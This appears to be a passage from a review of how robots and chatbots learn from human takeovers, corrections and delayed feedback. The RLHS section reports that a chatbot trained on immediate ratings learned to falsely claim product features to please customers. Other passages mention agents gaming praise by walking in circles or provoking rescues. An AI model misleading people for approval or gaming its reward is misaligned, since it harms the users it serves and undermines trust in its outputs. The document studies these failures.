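The comparisons alone don't constrain the cost enough, so LfDI also adds random noise to the expert's actions and trains the cost to equal the size of the noise. Finally, it trains the policy to copy the expert wherever the expert was in control and to keep the learned cost low everywhere else.

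### Does the delay label help?

Zhu and colleagues tested LfDI on three simulated driving tasks with human experts. A run ended if the car left the road, drove on the wrong side or hit another vehicle. They compared LfDI with three other methods. The first, expert intervention learning, treats the moments just before a takeover as bad. The second learns from people's comparisons of pairs of runs, and the third learns a cost function only from noise added to expert actions.

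| Method | Highway: terminated | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: terminated | Intersection: completed | Intersection: terminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Expert intervention learning | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Human comparisons | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Noise only | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

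In the highway test, the LfDI car travelled much farther than the others before its run ended, though slightly more slowly than most. Expert intervention learning did worst, crashing every time. It assumes that behaviour is good if no takeover follows soon afterwards, so when takeovers come late, it labels a lot of dangerous driving as safe.

At the intersection, LfDI didn't complete the task more often, and it was only slightly better at avoiding crashes. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the completion rate is limited there because other simulated cars sometimes crash and block the road. The best the agent can do then is avoid hitting them.

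Part of LfDI's lead in the highway experiment comes from extra data from runs that nobody supervised, in which crashes automatically received label 4. Without these runs, its termination rate was 0.50, still well below 0.85. The highway experiment also used more than 2,200 takeovers, the most of any test, which favours a method built to learn from them.

LfDI also depends on the quality of the labels. During data collection, Zhu and colleagues gave each expert a target threshold as guidance. When they used these targets as labels instead of asking what had actually happened, the highway termination rate rose from 0.34 to 0.58. That still beats the other methods, so even poor labels carry useful information. But the result doesn't show how accurately ordinary users would judge their own lateness. Someone who was late because they weren't paying attention may not know when the trouble started,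 and may have missed a dangerous stretch entirely, which LfDI would then count as acceptable.

On the humanoid, with 150 takeovers, LfDI scored 3,863, against 3,739 for learning from comparisons and 3,344 for HG-DAgger. The lead over comparisons was small relative to the variation between results. The expert was a program that followed the threshold rule exactly, which no person would do. All these tests were in simulation, so nobody has yet shown that the method works on a physical robot, where a late takeover can damage something and the person has to watch a real machine instead of a screen.

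### Rating advice before the outcome is known

A chatbot helps a customer choose a television and then asks for a rating. The customer is pleased because the chatbot said the cheapest model has 8K resolution. It doesn't, but the customer won't find out until later. If developers train the chatbot on these ratings, they reward it for making products sound good.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe this as a difference between two values. The *foresight value* is how well the customer expects things to turn out, given what they believe after the conversation. The *hindsight value* is how well things turn out on average in a model of the world that doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. Both use the same preferences and sum of discounted rewards, and they differ only in where the probabilities come from. The foresight value takes them from the customer's beliefs, which the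 chatbot can influence.

Suppose a television has a 20% chance of meeting the customer's requirement, and is worth +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. The chatbot claims that the television meets the requirement, which raises the customer's confidence to 90%. The foresight value of buying it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the hindsight value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the chatbot had admitted it didn't know, the customer would have bought nothing, which is worth 0. Training therefore rewards the false claim if it uses immediate ratings and the honest answer if it uses hindsight.

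Liang and colleagues simulate outcomes because waiting for real ones would be slow and letting people suffer bad ones would be unethical. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates what the customer buys and whether it meets their needs. The evaluator sees this outcome before giving feedback.

They also prove how much hindsight is enough in principle. If the evaluator sees N steps of consequences and follows the exponential choice rule, the consequences they haven't seen can shift the difference between two options by at most

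γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this is 9 with no hindsight, 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. So as hindsight increases, the evaluator's choices approach those of someone who could see the entire future. The proof covers only how far ahead the evaluator can see, and assumes that what they see is accurate.

### Simulated shoppers and real ones

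In the main tests, language models played the customers and the evaluators. Each customer had one firm requirement but usually couldn't see the products' features, and so had to rely on the chatbot. Liang and colleagues scored each purchase by its *true utility*: −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

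The researchers trained a small open model, Llama-2-7B, using two methods. With online reinforcement learning on immediate feedback, the average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility fell to −0.71 because customers mostly bought the wrong thing. With hindsight feedback, the rating was only 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18. The second method, which learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons, showed the same pattern less strongly, with a true utility of −0.51 under immediate feedback. The method that optimized the ratings more strongly therefore did more harm. The researchers found similar results for restaurant recommendations and course advice.

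They then ran a study with 200 people, who each used a chatbot that had learned from either immediate or hindsight feedback. Participants chose a product and rated the chatbot. Those who had bought something then found out whether it met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers decided whether to keep the product or return it.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
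|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The problem is easy to miss because, as the first row shows, a company that looked only at ratings from the end of the conversation would see no meaningful difference between the two chatbots. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, those ratings also had no significant correlation with true utility.

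This is good evidence that early ratings can mislead, but the setting made the effect easy to produce. Each customer had a single requirement and could get information only from the chatbot. The purchases were imaginary and the session took about five minutes, so participants learned about bad outcomes but did not experience them. The training feedback also came from a language model. In a separate check, that model preferred the same store as the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, which is encouraging, but ten is a small number.

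### What if the simulated future is wrong?

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't have to be accurate to remove the incentive to mislead. If it has no access to the conversation, the chatbot's claims can't affect how it simulates the product, so a false claim about a television's resolution can't make the simulated television better. But if the simulator receives the chatbot's claims and treats them as true, the chatbot again has an incentive to mislead.

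An inaccurate simulator can still train the chatbot to give bad recommendations. If it consistently overestimates how well cheap televisions work, the chatbot will learn to recommend them. Customers will then end up with bad products, even though the chatbot hasn't manipulated anybody.

Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by replacing the large model with the small one they were training. With online reinforcement learning, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. This suggests the simulator can be somewhat inaccurate and still be useful. However, it only had to determine whether a product had a required feature. Predicting whether a course will help someone's career is much harder, and the researchers acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect may need a more elaborate simulation.

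Hindsight can also be accurate but incomplete. In one example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot, trained with hindsight, said that only the $950 model qualified. The customer bought it and it did have the racks, so the simulated outcome didn't reveal the cheaper option. The true utility was 0.81 instead of 1. To penalise this kind of omission, the evaluator would also need to see the outcomes of the other choices.

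### How much does waiting cost?

An agent could avoid simulation errors by waiting for real results, but it would have to keep making decisions without knowing how earlier ones turned out. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) derives limits on how much reward the agent would lose as a result. The paper measures regret, which compares the agent's reward with that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. The limits depend on whether the world stays the same.

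If each option's results always come from the same distribution, the delay adds a fixed amount to the regret:

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δ_i · G_i.

Δ_i is how much worse option i is than the best option on average, and G_i is the expected maximum number of results from option i outstanding at any one time. If there are two options, the worse one loses 0.1 per use relative to the better one, and at most 99 results are ever outstanding, the delay adds at most 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 to the expected loss.

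If the results can change in any way at all, as if an opponent were choosing them, the limit is higher. Let R(n) be the limit on regret over n rounds without delay. With a constant delay of τ rounds, it becomes

(τ + 1) · R(n / (τ + 1)).

For a typical learner, R(n) grows like √n, which is 100 over 10,000 rounds. A delay of 99 rounds raises this to 100 × √100 = 1,000, ten times as much.

The difference arises because results for the same option are interchangeable only in a stable world. There, the agent can store results for option A and use one whenever its learning algorithm next selects A. For a changing world, Joulani and colleagues instead run many copies of the algorithm, each of which waits for its own result before deciding again. With a delay of 99 rounds, there are 100 copies, and each learns from only 1% of the decisions.

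Occasional very long delays do little damage. If delays are random and independent with an average of 99 rounds, the expected maximum number of results outstanding at once over 10,000 rounds is at most about 179, even though a single delay could be far longer.

These are upper limits, and Joulani and colleagues have matching lower limits only for cases where the agent also learns what the other options would have earned. The upper limits also rely on assumptions that human feedback often breaks. One is that every result carries a timestamp showing which decision it belongs to, so the agent has no credit assignment problem. This holds for a product return with an order number, but not for a press on a "good" button. Another is that the agent's choices don't affect which situations it faces next, so the limits don't directly cover a robot whose early mistake puts it in a worse position later.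 More recent work often makes stricter assumptions about timing. For example, *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction* (2025) assumes that every result arrives after the same fixed number of steps.

The effect of delayed feedback on a shopping-advice chatbot depends on how many decisions it makes while it waits, not on how many days pass. If it advises 1,000 customers a day and results take three weeks, 21,000 results are outstanding at any time. A bad recommendation that loses 0.1 per customer could lose 2,100 in total before the first result arrives. Testing new advice on a small share of customers would reduce this loss.

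Joulani and colleagues also assume that the length of a delay is unrelated to the result. But somebody whose new television lacks 8K resolution may complain the same evening, while a satisfied customer may take weeks to leave a review, or never leave one. An agent that learns from whatever feedback has arrived so far would then underestimate how good its advice was.

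## When do people step in, and what does the timing reveal?

A person watches a robot arm carry a mug for four seconds, then takes hold of it. The correction shows where they want the mug. The four-second wait is also evidence, because the person could have stepped in sooner. To use this evidence, the robot needs a model of what makes people step in. Zhu and colleagues assumed that small faults add up until the person steps in. Others assume that people react to what the robot is doing at that moment. Data from real people on this question is recent and limited.

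### Treating silence as "good enough"

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, assume that whatever the robot did while the person left it alone was good enough, and that whatever it did just before a takeover was bad. The person's own actions then show how to recover. Their method, *expert intervention learning*, has the robot learn a cost for every action in every situation and always pick the cheapest action. Each part of a run limits what the cost can be:

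| Part of the run | Requirement | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| The person leaves the robot alone | cost ≤ B | cost − B |
| The last steps before a takeover | cost > B | B − cost |
| The person is in control | Their action costs less than any alternative | The total amount by which it costs more |

The researchers fix the threshold B at 0. Suppose the robot drives a car for 50 steps before the person takes over, and the designer marks the last 15 as bad. If the robot currently gives step 10 a cost of 0.3, the penalty is 0.3, and training pushes the cost down. A cost of −0.5 or −5 would carry no penalty, because the robot can't tell from the person's silence which of two acceptable actions is better. The robot learns which actions the person will tolerate, which takes less data than learning to rank all actions.

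In one test, a one-tenth-scale car learned to take a sharp corner without crashing after 311 steps of expert control, about a minute. HG-DAgger, which learns only from the expert's recoveries, needed 223 steps, but its final steering was about 60% jerkier. Most of its data showed a driver swerving away from walls, so the car wove from side to side.

The method assumes that the person is watching and takes over as soon as the robot's behaviour becomes unacceptable, but this wasn't the case in Zhu and colleagues' highway test. The researchers also guessed the figure of 15 steps, basing it on how far ahead the car plans rather than on measured reaction times.

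The expert in the car test had instructions to step in as consistently as possible. In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) tested an inconsistent simulated expert, which often scored similar-looking situations very differently. The robot learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. The researchers think a novice might have a similar effect.

### Modelling the decision to step in

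Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, replace the fixed boundary with a decision. They ask whether you would stop a robot that is moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter, and whether you would bother if the jar were plastic. Their model gives the probability of stepping in as

Φ(value of the person's action − expected value of the robot's action − c),

where c is the effort of taking over, and Φ is the standard normal curve, which turns any number into a probability (0 becomes 50%). To take made-up numbers, suppose steering around the jar is worth 3 and c is 1. If the jar is glass, the person expects the robot's next move to be worth 1, and the probability is Φ(1), or 84%. If it is plastic, the expected value is 2.5 and the probability falls to 31%.

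The person has to decide whether to step in before seeing the robot's next action, so the model bases that decision on what they expect the robot to do. The robot trains two networks together, one for its own policy and one for what the person thinks it will do. It learns both when the person takes over and when they don't.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with ten people who supervised a real arm fitting an octagonal block into a hole. People stepped in about 30–40% of the time. The model predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network did, and better than always guessing that nobody would step in. In a separate test, a robot trained this way reached 80% success after four rounds of three supervised runs each.

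However, the model considers only the current situation and a few previous steps that the researchers include in its input. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait to step in until the robot fails in a way they can still correct, which the model doesn't capture. The model also assumes that people accurately predict what the robot will do.

### People react to a bad stretch

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied how real people behave instead of simulating their behavior. Eight people, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, producing 24 runs and about 200,000 steps. The researchers also trained a separate agent to do each task well and used its value function, V*, as a reference. In these tasks, V* roughly measures how many steps remain until success.

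People tended to take over after V* had levelled off or fallen over the preceding steps, and this held for every participant and every task. They don't seem to have been reacting to poor actions, because the robot's actions were hardly any worse when people stepped in than when they didn't. The timing also fits an observation in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) that people tend to step in when a robot has trouble getting into a bottleneck, and hand back control once it is through.

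The procedure may have influenced this result. Participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers told them to do this, the finding partly reflects the instructions. A single action also moves the arm only slightly, so even a poor one may be hard for the person to notice and hard to detect in the data.

The corrections were often poor. On average, a person's corrective action left the robot 3.16 times as many steps from the goal as the best action would have, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took control. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of cases. These figures may make the corrections look somewhat worse than they were, because V* is a learned estimate and could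 undervalue a good approach that the reference agent rarely used, such as grasping an object from the other side.

### How good is the progress model?

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the finding into a simple rule for simulating people. At each step, the simulated person is more likely to take over if

V*(now) − V*(k steps ago) < δ.

The values k = 9 and δ = −0.158 best fit the human data. The researchers describe people as reacting to stalled progress, but because δ is negative, the fitted rule is triggered only when the robot loses ground, not when it stands still. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a value of 1 for success, a drop from 0.80 to 0.64 would be just enough to trigger it, which is equivalent to the goal moving from about 22 steps away to about 44.

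On human data that the researchers had held back, the rule did better than its rivals but was still a poor predictor:

| Rule for predicting takeovers | Share of predictions that were right | Share of takeovers it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Poor current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

More than four in five of the takeovers this rule predicted didn't happen. The data is better evidence against the idea that people react to single actions than for the rule itself.

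A simulated person can still be useful without predicting individual takeovers, as long as it shows which learning methods will work with real people. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this by having four people supervise six methods on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs in total. They ranked the methods by final success, then repeated the experiment with simulated people. The progress rule gave the same ranking as the real people, a correlation of 1.0, and the other two rules matched the real people's ranking less well.

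If all rankings were equally likely, the chance of an exact match would be 1 in 720, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the test compares only one ranking of six methods, and two of those are versions of the researchers' own. A rule could get much of the order right just by separating methods that learn something from methods that fail completely. The rule also requires V*, so researchers can use it to simulate people on tasks an agent can already do, but a robot still learning a task can't use it directly.

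### Using corrections as hints

Since people's corrections are often mediocre, a robot that copies them closely will repeat their faults. Q-OIL, the learning method in Teegavarapu and colleagues' paper, instead treats a correction as a hint about where to explore. The robot gets a small bonus, b, for every step the person controls, on top of the ordinary reward for finishing the task.

This could easily teach the robot to get into trouble so that somebody rescues it, much as the agents in Knox and Stone's experiments learned to walk in circles for praise. Reinforcement learning passes value backwards, from each situation to the actions that led to it. If the person takes over for ten steps, with a bonus b of 0.025 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the mistake that made them take over would gain about 0.24 in value.

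Q-OIL prevents this with two critics, which are networks that estimate future reward. They train towards different targets:

task critic: r + γ · Q_task(next step)

optimistic critic: r + b + γ · Q_task(next step).

Here r is the task reward and Q_task is the task critic's estimate. The optimistic critic adds the bonus for the current step but uses the task critic's estimate, which excludes bonuses, for all later value. Each step under human control therefore gains 0.025, while the mistake before the takeover gains nothing. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the optimistic estimate and, more weakly, to copy the person. As takeovers become rarer, so do bonuses, and the task reward becomes the main influence on the policy.

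In simulation, performance stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5 with separate critics, but a single critic failed at the high end of that range. Q-OIL's lead over other methods grew as the simulated expert got weaker. With a perfect expert, copying the corrections worked about as well as Q-OIL.

The researchers then trained a real robot arm to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and instructions into movements, on two tasks for a two-armed robot. They compared it with a method that learned from the same kinds of data but gave no bonus.

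| | Without bonus | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket (30 attempts) | 0% | 50% |
| Pouring coffee beans into a beaker (10 attempts) | 30% | 70% |
| Training steps under human control, backpack | 25% | 18% |
| Training steps under human control, coffee | 24% | 11% |

These differences are large, but one person supervised all three single-arm tasks, and the two-armed results seem to come from one training run per method. The results also don't show when people step in. Q-OIL gives every takeover the same bonus, whatever prompted it, so its success supports treating corrections as hints but leaves the progress rule untested on real robots.

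### Inferring the goal from the timing

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a block towards a red hole and somebody grabs the arm halfway. A grab at that moment would be surprising if the block belonged in the red hole, but would make sense if it belonged in a blue one. The timing is therefore evidence about the goal even before the person moves the arm.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested this idea on data from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes into matching holes. The data covers 7,435 trials and 3,585 corrections. Some of the arm's planned paths led to the wrong hole or slightly to the side of the right one.

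Their timing model is a neural network that takes seven measures of the arm's motion at each step, such as whether it is heading straight for the goal and how clearly its path shows its destination. For each possible goal, the network estimates the probability that the person will have stepped in by each moment. If that probability is 30% at one step and 34% at the next, the chance that they step in between those steps is 4%. No single measure was essential, but the network predicted takeovers better than one that received only a measure of the path's efficiency, especially when the data included late corrections.

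To infer the goal, Wang and colleagues combined the timing with where the person gripped the arm and which way they first moved it:

P(goal | time, place) ∝ P(time | goal)^0.8 · P(place | goal)^0.2.

Suppose a grab at this moment has a probability of 4% if the goal is blue and 1% if it is green, while the place has a probability of 30% under blue and 50% under green. The place alone would favour green, at 63%. With the timing included, blue becomes the better guess, at 73%. (The researchers chose the weight of 0.8 because it worked best on this dataset, which may flatter the combination a little.)

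Combining timing and place gave a more accurate estimate of the goal than either alone when the corrections came from the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the planned movement. When the last corrections were included, the combination did worse than place alone. Once a correction was over, timing didn't help the robot determine exactly where the shape had to go. People usually let go of the arm very close to the goal, so the place where they let go already revealed almost everything. Timing might add more in a task where the end of a correction is less revealing, but nobody has shown this yet.

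The advantage also applies to only a minority of corrections, because about three quarters of the 3,585 came in the last tenth of the planned movement. The task may explain this late timing, since people can hardly tell that a block will narrowly miss its hole until it gets there.

### Comparing the moments before a takeover

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* uses the 876 corrections that came earlier than that. It compares the corrected path with the planned one, and also compares moments before the takeover under two hypotheses: either the robot's behaviour gets steadily worse, or it improves up to a peak and then declines. The data don't show where the peak was, so the method alternates between estimating its position and learning the values that fit that estimate.

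The researchers tested how well the learned values could identify the goal and how well they could forecast the time left until the person stepped in. Lower numbers are better in both columns:

| Comparisons used in training | Error in the goal | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected against planned path, moment by moment | 0.07 | 1.18 seconds |
| Steady decline before the takeover | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |
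| Peak, then decline | 0.24 | 1.11 seconds |

A robot can infer a person's goal better from the correction itself than from the moments before it, but those moments better predict when the person will step in. A model that used both sources did well at both tasks, but it wasn't significantly better at finding the goal than the moment-by-moment comparison alone. This agrees with the earlier finding that timing adds little once the robot has seen the whole correction. The combined model also worked about as well for people whose corrections it had never seen.

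The forecasting test was fairly easy, however, because it included only runs in which somebody stepped in, and it gave the model the true goal. It doesn't show that a robot could identify which runs need help. The learned values also haven't yet guided a robot's behaviour.

### Does the robot's history matter?

These studies all suggest that the quality of the robot's current action only weakly predicts when people step in. The evidence that people respond to the robot's recent history is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues conclude from their timing model that history matters, but the simpler network they compared it with also had access to the history, so the comparison shows only that several measures are better than one. In the follow-up paper, shuffling the order of past values made most forecasts worse, but shuffling also hides which value is the latest, so forecasts would get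 worse even if people reacted only to the present. The most direct evidence is the human data in Q-OIL, which comes from eight people.

None of this rules out MILE. In the follow-up paper, MILE did worse than the combined model at both tasks, but the researchers had to adapt it to learn values instead of a policy. Teegavarapu and colleagues didn't test MILE. Under their rival rule, people react only to poor actions, whereas under MILE, stepping in depends on what the person expects. Someone who sees a robot stuck at a hole and expects it to stay stuck would step in under MILE too.

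Progress was the best predictor in Q-OIL, but Wang and colleagues' timing model mostly improved when they removed the distance to the goal. This apparent disagreement is partly because distance isn't the same as progress, since an arm can be far from the goal and approaching it steadily. The robots also failed in different ways. Wang and colleagues' arm moved smoothly towards the wrong place, so people could object to its direction. The arm in Q-OIL was still learning and could fumble around the right object, in which case people would learn more from its lack of progress than from its direction at any moment.

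People's tolerance also depends on how well the robot has done before. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise an arm through 64 attempts at the shape task. For half of them, the arm's planned paths would succeed 75% of the time, and for the other half 25%. People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the incompetent arm (p < 0.0001) and were more likely to give unnecessary corrections to the competent one (p = 0.017). The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust the competent arm and let its mistakes pass.

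Perhaps people gave up on the bad robot. The researchers had told them it was learning from their corrections, but it wasn't, so nothing they did made it better. A robot that did learn might have kept them engaged for longer.

If the same thing happens with learning robots, silence is least reliable as a sign of approval at the start of training, when the robot fails most often. Expert intervention learning would then label many of those failures as good enough. Loftin and colleagues estimate how often each person stays silent after a mistake, which could help, but the robot would have to keep updating the estimate as its performance changed.

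## Can an agent learn from takeovers without inferring a reward?

When a person takes over from a robot, the robot gets a recording of what the person did in a situation the robot was handling badly. It could use the recording to work out what the person wants, as earlier robots did with pushes. It could also skip that step and learn directly how to act, an approach that has produced some of the strongest results on real robots.

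### Why copying a good driver isn't enough

The simplest direct method is *behavioural cloning*, which records a person doing the task and trains a policy to predict what they did in each situation. But the recordings only cover situations that a competent person gets into. If the cloned policy drifts towards the edge of the road, it has no example of how to get back, so its next action will probably be worse, and small errors compound.

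Ross, Gordon and Bagnell put a limit on the damage in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs at most 1, and the policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations the person visited. Its total cost can then exceed the person's by as much as

T²ε.

The chance of a mistake somewhere in the run is about Tε, and after that mistake the policy might get everything wrong for up to T steps. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, roughly one run in ten contains a mistake, and the extra cost is at most 10. Doubling the length of the task raises that limit to 40.

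If the policy instead has an error rate of ε in the situations that it reaches itself, the limit is

uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the person took over straight afterwards. If the person can always recover within about five steps, u is about 5, and the limit is 0.5 for 100 steps and 1 for 200. But if a mistake is impossible to undo, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. A low ε may also be harder to achieve here, because the policy gets into a wider range of situations than the person did.

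Ross and colleagues proposed *DAgger* (short for dataset aggregation) to train a policy on the situations it reaches itself. The policy first learns from demonstrations. It then does the task while the expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken. The policy retrains on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats.

In tests on a racing game whose track floats in space, cloning didn't improve with more laps from the human expert, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of about 1,000 labels each, and it never fell off after 15 rounds. In a Super Mario game, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its demonstrations never showed how to get unstuck.

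### Letting the person hold the wheel

In DAgger, people have to say how they would steer while something else is steering. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people do this badly because they rely on feeling the car respond. Some versions of DAgger switch control back and forth at random, which can feel to the driver like a lag in the steering.

In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the person takes over when they think it's necessary and keeps control until they hand it back. The policy learns only from the person's actions during these takeovers and from the initial demonstrations. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the method is a poor fit for tasks where people can't spot danger and react quickly.

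The researchers tested HG-DAgger on a car weaving between parked cars, starting with 10,000 recorded actions and adding at most 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, it learned faster and more steadily than DAgger. On a real car with simulated obstacles, HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and left the road once, while behavioral cloning had one collision and left the road six times. The researchers warn that there was too little real driving to draw firm conclusions.

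HG-DAgger also records the policy's "doubt" whenever the person takes over. The policy is a group of neural networks, and doubt measures how much their outputs differ. The average doubt at the later takeovers serves as a warning threshold. In simulation, the trained policy collided about 12 times as often when it started above this threshold as when it started below. However, doubt shows only that a situation is unfamiliar, not whether the person would object to the policy's next action.

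### Treating the takeover as a penalty

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLIF* that the decision to intervene can be more informative than the correction. People can often see that something is going wrong even if they can't do the task well themselves. In the paper's example, a policy that copies a driver's emergency stop learns to brake hard but not to avoid emergencies.

Their method gives a reward of −1 for the action just before a takeover and 0 for everything else, then runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The penalty spreads backwards to the actions that led to the takeover. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action that makes a takeover certain five steps later has a value of about −0.59, so the car learns to keep its distance. (Q-OIL, from the previous section, does nearly the reverse: it rewards steps under human control and stops that reward from spreading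 backwards.)

An agent that maximises praise may walk in circles to collect it. RLIF avoids this problem because it gives no praise and only penalises takeovers, but a robot can then get a perfect score by standing still, unless someone also takes over when it stalls.

Luo and colleagues compared RLIF with HG-DAgger using simulated experts of varying skill. These are the results with the weakest experts, on a scale where a reference expert scores 100:

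| Task | Expert's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF | RLIF, takeovers at random times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robotic hand | about 10 | 29 | 64 | 28 |
| Walking | about 20 | 12 | 103 | 19 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 25 | 108 | 75 |

The robots did far better than their teachers, but the teachers were unusual because a separate value function decided when they stepped in. This let them judge well even though they acted badly. Performance fell when the researchers made that function less accurate. The simulated expert also usually stepped in when its own action would have been clearly better than the robot's, but the human data in Q-OIL suggests that this describes real people poorly.

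RLIF did work with a real person, though. A robot arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole from camera images, reaching 100% success after 20 minutes, including resets and pauses. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success. These results suggest that the timing of the person's takeovers doesn't have to match the simulated rule, at least when an experienced user supervises a short task.

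### Adding corrections to a task reward

If a designer can recognise success, the robot doesn't have to rely on takeovers for its reward. HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, first trains an image classifier to recognise a finished task. Collecting the examples usually takes about five minutes. The robot gets a positive reward when the classifier detects success and no reward otherwise. In some tasks, it also gets a small penalty for moving the gripper.

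The robot starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, then practises while a person watches and takes over when necessary. It keeps human actions in one store and all of its practice, including the takeovers, in another. Each training batch draws equally from both, so human actions make up a larger share of the training batches than of the data collected. The policy follows a critic that estimates how likely each action is to lead to success, so the robot doesn't have to copy the human actions.

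Luo and colleagues advise people not to repeatedly take over for long stretches and finish the task, especially early in training, because the critic then overestimates how well the robot is doing.

They compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, giving both the same number of practice runs and a similar amount of correction. These are five of the tasks, with 100 test trials each:

| Task | Training time | Success, HG-DAgger | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, HG-DAgger | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
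|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Clipping a cable in place | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fitting a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

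Across the ten tasks where both methods learned from takeovers, the average success rate was 54% for HG-DAgger and 100% for HIL-SERL. HIL-SERL also completed tasks faster, because its discount factor makes early success worth more than late success. HG-DAgger trains a policy to copy the operator, with no reward for finishing sooner than a slow operator would.

Corrections seem essential for some tasks but not all. Without them, and with 200 demonstrations instead of 20 to 30, the same system reached 48% on the memory card task and 0% on the dashboard task. It reached 100% at flipping an object in a pan, which happens too fast for anyone to correct usefully.

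The share of time under human control fell to zero during training, whereas people had to keep intervening with HG-DAgger. That share understates the human effort, since someone still had to supervise each task for an hour or more, and every new task needed its own classifier, demonstrations and practice.

### Corrections for large robot models

Vision-language-action models first learn broad skills from large amounts of robot data, so corrections only have to improve a policy that already partly works. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained one such model, π∗0.6, with a method called RECAP (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025).

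The robot attempts a task many times, sometimes with an operator who can take over, and people label each attempt as a success or failure. A value function learns to predict how many steps remain until success. RECAP uses these predictions to check whether each stretch of 50 steps made more progress than expected. Suppose the function predicts that 300 steps remain, and after the robot takes 50 steps, it predicts 230. The robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50, an advantage of +20. If the prediction had fallen only to 270, the advantage would be −20.

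RECAP turns these numbers into a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". It typically sets the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own data counts as positive. In this method, called *advantage conditioning*, the model learns to imitate all of the data, good and bad, with the label as part of its input. When the robot works alone, it always gets the positive label, so it imitates the better behaviour.

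Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues say that this is reasonable if experts always correct well. The people in Q-OIL's data often didn't correct well, but Physical Intelligence used expert operators.

Compared with the same model trained on demonstrations of each task, RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The espresso training used 414 attempts without corrections and 429 with them. Success rates were above 90% on every main task except the varied laundry, and the robot once made espresso for 13 hours straight.

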